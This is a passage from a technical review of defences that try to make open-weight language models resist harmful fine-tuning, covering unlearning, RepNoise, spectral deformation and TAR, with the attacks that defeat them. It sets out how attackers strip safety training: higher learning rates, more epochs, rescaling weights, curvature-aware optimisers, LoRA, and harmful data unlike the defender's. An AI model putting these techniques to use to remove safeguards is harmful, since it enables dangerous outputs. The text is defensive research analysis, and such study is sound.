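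*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B by splitting the activations on the text to forget into principal components, the first few of which accounted for most of the variance. Gradient ascent mainly changed these large components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them, but much less of the change along the small ones. Other unlearning losses produced the same pattern.

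The paper also derives an approximate formula for the fraction of the change that relearning reverses in one component after T steps:

fraction reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the component's variance and c is a positive constant. σ² has the same role as h² in the toy example. By the time an attack has reversed 90% of the change in a component with σ = 1, it has reversed only about 2% of the change in a component with σ = 0.1. Ascent mostly changes the large components, where an attacker can undo the changes fastest.

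The derivation replaces the network with a linear approximation and assumes that the attacker's text shares its main directions with the forgotten text. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker trains on similar harmful answers, and less so otherwise. The measurements support the general point without depending on the approximation.

### Attacks reuse what is already there

An attack that mainly uncovers existing abilities should leave the model close to where it was before the defence, while one that has to rebuild those abilities could leave it somewhere quite different.

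In the last-layer plots by Rosati and colleagues, an attack with 10,000 pairs at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ largely restored the original model's arrangement, which suggests the first outcome for the adversarial loss. Attacking the original model changed its arrangement only slightly, which suggests that producing harmful answers doesn't require a major reorganisation of the last layer.

Defeating RepNoise with the same amount of data took a learning rate nearly four times as high, 3 × 10⁻⁴. After the attack, the model's harmful and harmless representations were squeezed together in an arrangement unlike the original model's. A successful attack therefore does not always restore the original arrangement. The plots are too coarse to show how much of the underlying structure came back.

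*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) measures a similar return in Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to zero, and relearning brought it back to 78.2%. The average distance of the representations from the original model's, measured along principal components, was 31.7 after gradient ascent and 1.0 after relearning, so relearning reversed about 97% of the displacement.

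The attacked model's representations lined up with the original's, which is stronger evidence of reuse than the recovered accuracy alone. A network retrained from scratch could answer the same questions with its internal features in a different order, and its representations would not line up with the original's. But the measured distance between representations depends on which components are included, and the experiment used gradient ascent without a stability term.

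Another test gives the attacker none of the forgotten text. Chen and colleagues used GradDiff to make Llama-3.2-1B forget some of the fictitious authors in *TOFU*, then fine-tuned it only on the authors it was meant to remember. A score for how much of the forgotten text the model could reproduce rose from 0.123 to 0.256. A reference model that had learned only the retained authors scored about 0.06 after the same training. Since the training data did not contain the missing answers, the GradDiff model must have recovered them from information it still held.

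Adding the forgotten text to the attack raised the GradDiff score to 0.441. Some of that increase could come from the model learning the answers again, so the attack without that text is better evidence of reuse. *TOFU* tests memory for facts rather than refusal, but this result and the Yi-6B result are both consistent with the earlier probe finding that harmful fine-tuning added no detectable information about harmfulness.

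### Three ways to slow gradient descent

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues approach resistance through the standard theory of optimisation, without the transition probability. They ask which properties of a starting model determine how many steps gradient descent needs. For an idealised bowl-shaped loss and the best known method of its kind, this many steps are enough:

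steps ≈ √(2·C·d² / ε)

Here d is the distance between the starting weights and the solution, and ε is how far above the lowest loss the attacker will accept. C limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, so a large C means sharp curvature. Doubling d doubles the number of steps, as does quadrupling C. The formula gives an upper bound, so training may need fewer steps. It also assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have, so it is best read as a guide to what could slow an attack.

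A defence could leave the model in a poor local minimum, where harmful loss is high but every small step raises it further. Rosati and colleagues cite theory that such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find even when they exist. An attacker can also escape one by adding random noise to the training steps.

Another approach is to increase the distance to the harmful solution, which Rosati and colleagues associate with gradient ascent. However, fine-tuning does not move a pre-trained model far. A defended model is no further from a given harmful solution than the distance the defence moved it plus the distance from the original model to that solution. The original model is evidently close to the harmful solution if five training steps can remove a model's refusals. The stability condition limits how far the defence can move the model, because a model that moves very far from its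 original weights by ascent is likely to lose its other abilities.

In Chen and colleagues' measurements, ascent moved the weights very little. In Llama-3.2-1B, GradDiff moved them an average L2 distance of 0.57 from the original, and ascent alone moved them 0.88. Two methods that set selected weights to zero moved them about 80 to 120.

Moving the weights further does not reliably give more protection either. RMU and NPO moved the weights almost equally far, by 0.77 and 0.75, but after fine-tuning on a mixture of forgotten and retained text, the RMU model scored 0.742 for reproducing the forgotten text and the NPO model 0.331. Across 30 unlearned models, distance had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the amount of recovery, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. Without the models made by Chen and colleagues' own method, the correlation was only −0.10.

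These distances are between the original model and the unlearned one, whereas the theory concerns the distance from the unlearned model to the nearest solution that suits the attacker. The two can differ a great deal, because a defender might move the weights a long way in a direction that hardly affects harmful answers, or a short way in one that affects them strongly. A defender cannot easily measure the distance to the attacker's solution without running an attack to find it.

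The remaining possibility is to increase curvature, because sharp curvature in one direction can slow progress in all the others. Suppose a loss has two directions, one with a curvature of 1 and the other with a curvature of 10,000. Gradient descent becomes unstable in the sharp direction if the learning rate exceeds 2/10,000. At a rate of 1/10,000, each step covers one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance to the minimum in the gentle direction, so halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps. If both directions had a curvature of 1, one step at a learning rate of 0.5 would halve it.

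The adversarial loss doesn't appear to create sharp curvature. A weight matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and large singular values generally produce sharp curvature. Rosati and colleagues found that the singular values in the GradDiff model and the other models defended by training were close to the original model's.

Rosati and colleagues suggest instead that these defences create directions in which the particular loss the attacker wants to lower is flat. This fits the small gradients seen during failed attacks. It would also explain why GradDiff resisted the attack for 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but failed at higher rates, which give larger steps along those flat directions. When they moderately increased the curvature, without making training generally unstable, the attack on GradDiff succeeded in an average of 196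 steps, after previously failing in 510. The explanation is tentative because they inferred the flatness from how attacks behaved and did not measure it directly.

### Spectral deformation

Rosati and colleagues' own defence, spectral deformation (SpecDef), deliberately increases curvature. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large number, such as 10,000. It then adds a layer after each matrix that shrinks the result by the same factor, so the model's outputs stay almost the same.

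Training does not preserve that balance. A small change to one of the altered matrices can cause a very large change in the output. A normal learning rate therefore breaks the model, while a rate low enough to be stable makes almost no progress, partly because computers store weights with limited precision. The defence is meant to leave the attacker without a usable learning rate, whereas gradient ascent only changes the weights the attacker starts from.

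Multiplying singular values by as much as a billion changed Llama-3.1-8B's scores on five harmless benchmarks by no more than one percentage point. In attacks with BeaverTails data, a multiplier of one million made every run break down by the first check, after ten steps, at all five learning rates. Average harmfulness at that point was at most 0.04.

Smaller multipliers can help the attacker. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the undefended model needed an average of 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs passed that score or broke down after an average of 33 steps, with a final harmfulness of 0.67. Rosati and colleagues attribute this kind of speed-up to larger gradients that are not yet large enough to make training unstable. Steeper gradients helped the attack here, contrary to the argument in *Representation Noising*.

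SpecDef also blocks useful fine-tuning. It changes the curvature for every kind of text, so the law firm that wants to train on its contracts faces the same obstacle as the attacker. SpecDef therefore fails the trainability condition, although a developer could accept that if their main aim were to prevent people from removing safeguards by accident.

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows about this kind of defence can restore normal training speed by enlarging the model. The required size grows linearly with the amount of correction, but only logarithmically with the defender's multiplier, so making the multiplier a thousand times larger increases the computation needed for the attack by less than a thousandfold. The extra computation might deter someone with a single graphics processor, but probably not a well-funded group.

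The proof covers defences that slow training by changing the singular values of a network's weight matrices, under some technical assumptions about the network's other components. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any method that works by slowing convergence, but they rely on earlier research rather than a proof for poor local minima and weight distance. They also leave open whether a defence could align flat directions with harmful training more durably than existing methods do. Raising the learning rate is usually enough to defeat the adversarial loss, so an attacker hardly needs the method that was proved to work.

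## Whether a deeper change lasts longer

The adversarial loss can make a harmful answer very unlikely while leaving the model's internal representation of that answer intact. RepNoise, the main defence in *Representation Noising*, adds a loss term that pushes harmful representations towards random noise at every layer. Rosati and colleagues argue that this removes information the attacker would otherwise reuse, so harmful fine-tuning takes longer. RepNoise resisted attacks that defeated the adversarial loss, but it was fragile, and several of the paper's results do not fit this explanation.

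### The noise term

The argument for RepNoise relies on the data processing inequality, which implies that the output cannot contain more information about the input text X than the representation Z does. Gradient ascent at the output can leave the mutual information I(X; Z) high. Lowering it would limit what any later layer could extract about X, including one that an attacker retrains.

Suppose the representations of every harmful text came at random from one and the same distribution. Seeing a representation would then give no clue about which text produced it. In the theory, the noise term measures the distance from that state with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

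ℓ_noise = KL( p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I) )

N(0, I) is Gaussian noise, with a mean of zero and a variance of one in every coordinate. The full objective is:

L_RepNoise = ℓ_stability − β · ℓ_ascent + α · ℓ_noise

Calculating the KL divergence requires the probability of each possible representation, and a defender has only a sample of them. The implementation therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of samples directly. It needs a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. A Gaussian kernel such as k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2) gives 1 for identical points and almost 0 for distant ones. With z and z′ standing for harmful representations and n and n′ for noise samples:

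MMD² = average k(z, z′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 · average k(z, n)

In an invented example, each representation is a single number. Two harmful texts have representations 2.9 and 3.1, and the noise samples are −1 and 1. The average kernel value is 0.99 within the harmful texts, 0.57 within the noise and 0.07 between the two groups, so MMD² is about 1.42. If training moves the harmful representations to −0.9 and 1.1, MMD² falls to about 0.003.

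The example also shows a gap between the theory and the implementation. After training, the two harmful representations look like noise as a set, but they are further apart than before, so it is still easy to tell which text produced each one. The KL term in the theory would rule this out because it requires each text's distribution to match the noise, but the MMD loss in the implementation compares only the whole batch with the noise. A low noise loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the representations have lost information about the text.

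### One training step

Each step of RepNoise starts with a batch of refusals and a batch of harmful answers to the same questions. The program masks the shared question and calculates the stability loss on the refusals. It then runs the harmful answers through the model. At every layer, it applies the language-model head to the activations to get a harmful loss, and it draws fresh noise and calculates the MMD between that noise and the activations. Finally, it averages both quantities over the layers, takes the logarithm of the average harmful loss, and updates the weights.

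The activations come from each layer's MLP, before the model adds them to the running total. After the addition, a layer's representation looks much like the previous layer's. Rosati and colleagues also tried other positions, such as after attention, but these worked less well.

β is the ascent weight in the formula above but the noise weight in the pseudocode, and the paper's other passages are also inconsistent. In the appendix on linear probes, β is the ascent weight, while according to the caption of a table comparing β values, it controls the amount of noise. A reported value of β could therefore refer to either weight.

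The main version trains for one epoch on 10,000 pairs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, with α = 1 and β = 0.001. Training took just under two hours on four A40 GPUs, compared with 26 minutes for the attack on 10,000 pairs.

### Resistance

In the six BeaverTails attacks on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the adversarial-loss model scored between 0.26 and 0.77 for harmfulness, while the RepNoise model scored between 0.08 and 0.13. The RepNoise scores are slightly above the original model's 0.05, so RepNoise fails if the threshold φ is set there. After the strongest attack, a GPT-4 model gave the RepNoise model's answers an average grade of 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.27 for the undefended model's.

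RepNoise also did well on toxic continuations, scoring 0.00, 0.05 and 0.07 at the three learning rates. The undefended model scored 0.74 and 0.71 at the two higher rates.

Rosati and colleagues repeated the BeaverTails attacks on Llama-2-13b-Chat and four Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, after tuning the defence separately for each. No defended model scored above 0.12, and many scored 0.00. The researchers warn that very low scores often come from a model that can no longer write coherently. Halfway through an attack, for example, the defended 4-billion-weight Qwen model answered a question about stealing corn with "corn corn is considered stolen". The larger Llama model kept giving fluent refusals.

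The main model also broke down at some learning rates. It scored 0.00 with broken text at 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, but 0.04 with fluent text at 5 × 10⁻⁵. A broken model is useless to the attacker, so the defence has worked in either case. But a breakdown suggests unstable training more than missing information that the attacker must slowly replace.

The results for plain Llama-2-7b, which has had no safety training, are a bigger problem for the theory. If RepNoise worked by erasing harmful information, it should also protect a model that has never learned to refuse. RepNoise lowered this model's harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack, but after fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs at the lowest learning rate, the score was 0.63, against 0.71 without the defence. With 1,000 pairs at the highest rate, it was 0.73 with RepNoise and 0.74 without. However, the settings may have been wrong for this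 model, since RepNoise needs careful tuning.

### Stability and trainability

RepNoise hardly changed the main model's scores on seven standard benchmarks. The largest drop was on ARC, a set of school science questions, where accuracy fell from 74% to 72%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 45%.

These benchmarks missed a change in how the model responds to innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb. The original model fully answered 88% of such questions, and the RepNoise model 71%. Most of the difference came from partial refusals, which rose from 4% to 17%.

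RepNoise has a clear advantage in trainability over defences that slow down all fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the original and defended models on five harmless tasks that involved turning text into structured data. The two models' final scores were within 0.01 of each other on every task. A law firm, for example, could probably still adapt a RepNoise model to its contracts.

Harmless training can weaken the defence, though. After each of the five tasks, the researchers ran the weakest BeaverTails attack. The defended model scored between 0.00 and 0.08 after four of the tasks, but 0.27 after training on news reports in Dutch and English.

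They also fine-tuned a version of RepNoise on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions that had weakened Llama's refusals in earlier work. Its average harmfulness grade from GPT-4 rose from 1.16 to 2.13, while the original model's rose from 1.02 to 1.68. The paper describes this as a successful defence, but the defended model ended up more harmful than the undefended one. RepNoise helped a little against fine-tuning on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant, with a final grade of 3.4 instead of 4.2.

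### Where RepNoise fails

An attacker can defeat RepNoise by fine-tuning at a higher learning rate or for more steps. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 pairs, the model's harmfulness reached 0.74. A second epoch at 8 × 10⁻⁵ was also enough. RepNoise increases the training an attack needs, but an attacker can still easily do that much.

Small changes to the defence's own training can also ruin the defence. The table gives harmfulness after the strongest attack in the main comparison, which used 10,000 pairs at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵.

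| Change to RepNoise's training | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 |
| Two epochs instead of one | 0.78 |
| β = 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.38 |
| β = 4 | 0.65 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 | 0.77 |
| 2,500 pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |

The paper's table shows the model with seed 17 failing after one epoch, but its text says that model withstood three epochs at the same learning rate. Even if the text is right, the model with seed 7 failed, so the main result depends partly on luck.

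A defender could train many versions of a model and release the one that best survives testing. Rosati and colleagues suggest that a more thorough search would improve the method. But a version chosen because it survives one set of attacks may not survive others, and the attacker can try as many attacks as their resources allow.

Training the defence for a second epoch, or at a higher learning rate, left the model about as harmful after the attack as one without a defence. This also weighs against the theory that erased information causes the resistance. Both changes let the noise term alter the model more, so under that theory both should have helped, at least until the model's other abilities suffered.

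### Unfamiliar harmful text

RepNoise generalises well within BeaverTails. When the researchers left one of five types of harm, such as violence or breaches of privacy, out of the defence data and then attacked with 1,000 examples of that type, the defended model scored 0.14 or less. Using separate random halves of the data for defence and attack made little difference.

The defence doesn't protect the model against fine-tuning on a similar dataset from another source. HEX-PHI is a set of 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote to test fine-tuned models. Rosati and colleagues generated harmful answers to these with a Llama model they had already attacked, then fine-tuned the model defended with BeaverTails data on 100 of the instruction-answer pairs for 25 epochs, or about 50 steps. Its harmfulness reached 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails pairs.

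Adding the other 230 HEX-PHI pairs to the defence lowered the score to 0.01. A defender who can guess the attacker's data may therefore be well protected, but the attacker can choose data the defender did not use.

The model was also vulnerable when the defence and the attack used different types of data, with harmful questions in one and toxic text in the other. After a defence using BeaverTails, the toxic-text attacks left the model with toxicity scores of 0.63 to 0.68. At the lowest learning rate, the defended model was more toxic than the undefended one, which scored 0.40.

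A general ability to describe crimes should help a model answer HEX-PHI prompts as much as BeaverTails prompts. The failure on HEX-PHI therefore suggests that RepNoise suppressed the model's response to a particular style of text without removing the knowledge behind it.

### Which part of the objective matters

RepNoise differs from the adversarial loss mainly in adding noise and applying ascent at every layer. The paper's ablations, which remove one part at a time, help separate the effects of these two changes, but their labels are confusing.

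The rows labelled "w/ noise" and "w/ ascent" appear to mean *without* noise and *without* ascent. According to the text, noise without ascent is worse than no defence, and only the "w/ ascent" row, which scores 0.77 in the weakest attack, fits that description. A second ablation table uses "w" in the same way. Otherwise, its row "w mask + layer-wise" would describe the complete method, yet that row's scores run from 0.36 to 0.78.

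On this reading, the published results cover four combinations. Each cell gives the scores after three attacks: 1,000 pairs at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 pairs at 8 × 10⁻⁵, and 10,000 pairs at 8 × 10⁻⁵.

| | Ascent only at the output | Ascent at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| No noise term | 0.26, 0.77, 0.77 | 0.08, 0.32, 0.71 |
| Noise term | 0.44, 0.69, 0.65 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.12 |

The top left cell is the adversarial loss, and the bottom right is RepNoise. Adding noise to output-only ascent made little difference overall. Applying ascent at every layer helped a lot against both attacks with 1,000 pairs, even without noise. Only ascent at every layer combined with noise withstood the strongest attack.

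The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the adversarial-loss baseline may also differ in its masking or use of the logarithm. Each cell comes from a single seed, and under the strongest attack, changing the seed can change RepNoise's result from 0.11 to 0.77, so the ablation can't show that the noise term is necessary against that attack. The evidence that ascent at every layer helps against attacks with 1,000 pairs is more convincing, because the benefit appears both with and without noise.

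This benefit supports a modest version of the depth theory, in which applying the loss at every layer works better than applying it only at the output. The benefit doesn't require the model to lose any information, because a representation at any layer can still contain information even when the language-model head predicts poorly from it.

### Freezing layers during the defence

The most direct test of depth froze part of Llama-2-7b-Chat while RepNoise trained the rest. The attacker could then train every layer as usual.

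| Part frozen during the defence | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 pairs | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 pairs | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Language-model head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| *No defence* | *0.47* | *0.74* | *0.73* |

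Freezing layers 0 to 10 removed the protection entirely, while freezing layers 20 to 31 barely affected it. The number of frozen layers can't explain this, because the groups are almost the same size. Rosati and colleagues conclude that an effective defence has to be deep.

Two of the scores seem to conflict. In the middle attack, freezing layers 20 to 31 gave a score of 0.13, while freezing only the last layer gave 0.67. The model's 32 layers are numbered from 0 to 31, so the first run should have frozen the last layer too. The appendix refers to the last layer as number 32, so the labels may be inconsistent. The difference could also be due to chance, given how much RepNoise varies between seeds.

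If 0.67 could be bad luck, so could the 0.55 beside it for layers 10 to 20. The right-hand column is more reliable. RepNoise scored between 0.09 and 0.12 under that attack with all three seeds the researchers tried, and 0.56 and 0.72 are far outside that range. The result for layers 0 to 10 is the strongest because it is the same in all three attacks.

In the weakest attack, the model with frozen early layers also did worse than the undefended one, scoring 0.73 against 0.47. Extra refusal training alone gave 0.75, and RepNoise without ascent gave 0.77. All three procedures train the model on refusals. A plausible explanation is that this training makes the model easier to attack, and that RepNoise can't make up for it without changing the early layers.

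The experiment shows where RepNoise needs to make changes, but not what those changes do. An early layer feeds every layer after it, so a change there can alter late representations even when the late layers are frozen. The settings were also tuned with all layers unfrozen, so a higher learning rate or a different β might have produced a working defence from the later layers alone.

### Resistance without a loss of information

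The linear probes can check whether a change in the early layers removes information. In the paper's main probe experiment, safe and unsafe text were clearly harder to tell apart in the RepNoise model than in the original model or the adversarial-loss model. But the experiment used an earlier version of RepNoise with β = 4, and in the comparison of settings, β = 4 scored 0.65 after the strongest attack.

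An appendix repeats the probes for β = 0.001, the setting that held harmfulness to 0.12 under the strongest attack. Average accuracy fell by only 0.003, or about nine of the 3,000 test texts, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The setting that clearly lowered the probes' accuracy did not resist this attack.

This is the paper's strongest evidence against its own explanation. It is not conclusive, because the β = 4 model in the probe experiment may have differed in other ways from the one in the comparison of settings. The better defence might also have removed detailed knowledge that probes for safe and unsafe text could not detect. But the paper's case for information removal relies heavily on the β = 4 probes, and those results cannot explain why a different model resisted attack.

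Two years later, in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control*, Rosati and colleagues proposed instead that RepNoise, like GradDiff, may slow fine-tuning by creating flat directions in the attacker's loss. To test this, they multiplied the largest singular values in 20 layers by ten and added layers that cancel this change's effect on the output.

Before rescaling, a Llama-3-8B model defended with RepNoise reached only 45.9% accuracy on hazardous biology questions after 510 steps of relearning. After rescaling, it passed 60% in an average of 26 steps, compared with 20 for the undefended model, which was also rescaled. Rescaling doesn't restore lost knowledge, so a lack of information cannot have been the main obstacle to relearning.

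Optimisers that adjust to curvature also recovered the knowledge quickly. With AdaHessian, the RepNoise model needed fewer steps than the undefended model at all three learning rates (65, 55 and 45, compared with 146, 60 and 56). These experiments used a different model and a different kind of harm from the BeaverTails tests, so the explanation might not apply to both.

### Empty representations that recover quickly

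Even perfect removal of information would not guarantee tamper resistance. Rosati and colleagues prove this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance* with a model that has two weights, a and b. The input X is −1 or +1, the correct answer is X, and the model outputs Z = a·b·X. The loss is ½(a·b − 1)².

Suppose the defender releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1. The output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The gradient on a is (a·b − 1)·b = −1, so a single step of size 1 raises a to 1 and makes every answer correct. If the defender instead sets both weights to zero, the output is the same, but both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. The amount of information in the output therefore doesn't determine how quickly the model recovers, or whether it recovers at all.

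An experiment with BERT-Tiny, a two-layer language model, resembles RepNoise more closely. The researchers trained the model to sort news stories, then made it forget the difference between world and business news while keeping two other categories. At every layer, their method pushed the representations of the unwanted categories towards randomly chosen representations of the other text.

Accuracy on the forgotten categories fell from 91.7% to 53.4%, close to guessing. A simple classifier could extract less information about them from the last layer than from a randomly initialised network. Fine-tuning took an average of 252 steps to restore the ability. But in one of the three runs, rescaling the attention weights before the attack cut the number of steps from 280 to 25 without changing the representations.

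A pretrained BERT-Tiny that had never learned to sort the stories needed only 75 steps. The scrubbed model was slower to learn the task than this untrained one, which is hard to explain by missing information alone. Both results come from a tiny classifier, and the rescaling result comes from a single run, but they show that a deep change can slow an attack for reasons that have little to do with the information left in the model.

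### Other defences that act on representations

Vaccine instead disturbs the activations of the inner layers while training the model to refuse, so that the refusals survive similar disturbances during fine-tuning. In the tests in *Representation Noising*, it reduced harmfulness from 0.47 to 0.28 in the weakest attack, but harmfulness was at least 0.70 in the other five. A later variant, T-Vaccine, disturbs only the layers with the largest gradients on harmful text.

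*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences, including Vaccine, on four models of 7 or 8 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails pairs for three epochs at three learning rates. All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released, although one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, every defended model finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's StrongREJECT score. The study did not include RepNoise, which earlier outside tests had found unreliable.

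*Safety Anchor* (2026) attributes such failures to redundancy. Many combinations of weights in a large model produce the same behaviour, so an optimiser blocked by a constraint in one place can find a way around it elsewhere. The paper makes the same point about methods that try to remove harmful representations, because these representations are spread so widely that a defender rarely finds them all.

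*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found that relearning quickly reversed changes along the largest components of a representation, so it proposes a method, MCU, that works on the minor components instead. This suggests a different sense of depth, since a defence could reach every layer and still be easy to undo if it changed only the largest components in each.

### How far depth explains the resistance

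Experiments on fine-tuning attacks show why it is risky to infer a cause from a location in the model. Lee (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six safety-trained models on harmful examples, then copied activations from each original model into its attacked version, layer by layer. Copying them beyond a certain depth restored refusals. In a Llama model, the effect reached half its maximum at layer 15, which might suggest that protecting the layers up to layer 15 would stop the attack.

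When Lee froze layers 0 to 17 during fine-tuning, the attack still worked, and the halfway point moved to layers 27 and 28. With 100 harmful examples, refusals stayed near zero in all six models. A linear classifier could still easily separate harmful from harmless prompts after the attack. The attacker had therefore found another way to produce the same behaviour, using information that was still in the model.

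The freezing experiment on RepNoise is still reasonable evidence that its protection depends on changes to the early layers, at least in Llama-2-7b-Chat with the published settings. The ablation also shows that ascent at every layer helps against smaller attacks. Neither result establishes that the protection comes from erasing information, and the probes and the rescaling attack both suggest that it doesn't.

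A better test would be to train RepNoise with several seeds, tune it separately for each set of frozen layers, and measure probe accuracy and resistance on the same models. If deeper changes last longer because they remove information, the models with the least information left should take the longest to attack. This should also hold after rescaling and on harmful text from a new source.

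## Defences trained against simulated attacks

A look-ahead defence checks during training whether its changes to the model slow down harmful fine-tuning. The adversarial loss and RepNoise also change the model in ways that should slow down such fine-tuning, but they don't include this check.

### An attack inside the training loop

Look-ahead training has two nested loops. The inner loop is the simulated attack: K steps of ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which turn the current weights θ into attacked weights θ′. The outer loop updates θ to minimise:

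L_look-ahead = ℓ_retain(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

The retain loss ℓ_retain keeps the released model useful. R penalises whatever the defender wants to prevent in the attacked model, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If R is the negative of the harmful loss, the objective is an adversarial loss whose ascent term is computed on the attacked model instead of the released one.

To update θ, the defender has to know how a change in the starting weights alters the attacked ones. For a one-step attack with learning rate η, the chain rule gives:

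gradient of R(θ′) with respect to θ = (I − η·H) · ∇R(θ′)

H holds the second derivatives of the harmful loss, one for every pair of weights, and I is the identity matrix. Each further attack step adds another such factor. Calculating them all takes a great deal of computation in a large model, so defenders usually drop them and apply ∇R(θ′) directly to θ. This first-order approximation assumes that the attack would move the weights by the same amount and in the same direction wherever it started.

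That assumption can make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose the model has a single weight, the harmful loss is bowl-shaped, and each attack step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the minimum. After 64 steps, about 0.1% of the distance is left. If the defender moves the starting point 1 unit further away, the attacker ends up only about 0.001 units further from the minimum, but the approximation counts the whole unit as a gain. It is accurate only in directions where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

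Henderson and colleagues introduced this approach to language models in 2023 with meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), an early use of an adversarial loss inside a simulated attack. They used it to stop a BERT-style model, which classifies text instead of writing it, from learning a task based on gender-bias data. The simulated attacker trained the model on the task for K steps, and the outer loop raised the attacker's average loss over those steps.

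### TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models that write text. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), is mainly meant to keep a model from answering questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

TAR starts with an unlearning step called Random Mapping. At every layer, this step pushes the representation of each token in hazardous text towards a random vector assigned to that token, while ordinary training on harmless text preserves other abilities. The look-ahead stage then makes 750 outer updates to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each update works as follows:

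1. The program picks a simulated attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along the way, it measures the penalty R on a separate batch of hazardous text and stores the gradient.
3. It returns to the weights from before the attack and computes the retain loss, which also penalises changes to the representations of harmless text.
4. It adds up the gradients, giving R four times the weight of the retain loss, and updates the weights.

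Reusing points along one attack saves a lot of computation, because each point serves as the end of a shorter attack. Training still took eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs.

Tamirisa and colleagues then tested the model against 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and two lasting 5,000. The table gives accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing scores 25%, and on the parts of MMLU unrelated to biology.

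| Defence | General knowledge | Hazardous biology before attack | Average after 28 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
| Look-ahead stage only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| MLAC, adapted | 49.1% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| TAR | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

Random Mapping alone hid the knowledge but barely protected it. The look-ahead stage alone gave moderate protection, and combining the two worked much better than either. Lengthening the simulated attacks by raising K from 8 to 64 also kept the attacker's loss high for more steps. These comparisons are good evidence that training against simulated attacks can add resistance to the attacks tested.

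But the resistance depended on which attacks the defender had simulated. Some simulated attackers trained on harmless text first and switched to hazardous text partway through. When training left these attackers out, average accuracy after the 28 attacks rose from 31.3% to 50.2%, and accuracy after a related 1,000-step attack rose from 24.7% to 63.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that a defender can patch specific weaknesses. It also means that an earlier version of TAR had little defence against an attack its developers had not yet thought of.

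One such gap remained in the finished TAR model, which did not withstand either of the two LoRA attacks among the 28. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a popular form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals, the more usual target of harmful fine-tuning. Here, the simulated attacker trained on harmful answers, and the penalty was a DPO loss that rewarded the attacked model for still preferring to refuse. After five real attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the undefended model. Before any attack, the TAR model complied more often than the undefended model, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

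### Cross-entropy or entropy in the outer loop

Tamirisa and colleagues also compared two choices of R, and in doing so tested an adversarial loss inside a simulated attack. One version maximised the attacked model's cross-entropy loss on hazardous text, up to a cap, as an ascent term would. The other maximised its entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens:

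entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so entropy is highest when each token has a probability of 1/128,256. The entropy and the loss on the correct token are then both ln 128,256, or about 11.76. A model that gives a probability of 0.999 to an irrelevant token and one in a million to the correct token, "First", has a higher loss, 13.8, but almost no entropy.

When the outer loop used cross-entropy, the defence learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss stayed low at later steps, so the attacker recovered quickly. When the outer loop used entropy, the attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that a defence should keep the attacker's loss high throughout the attack and not "simply raise its y-intercept".

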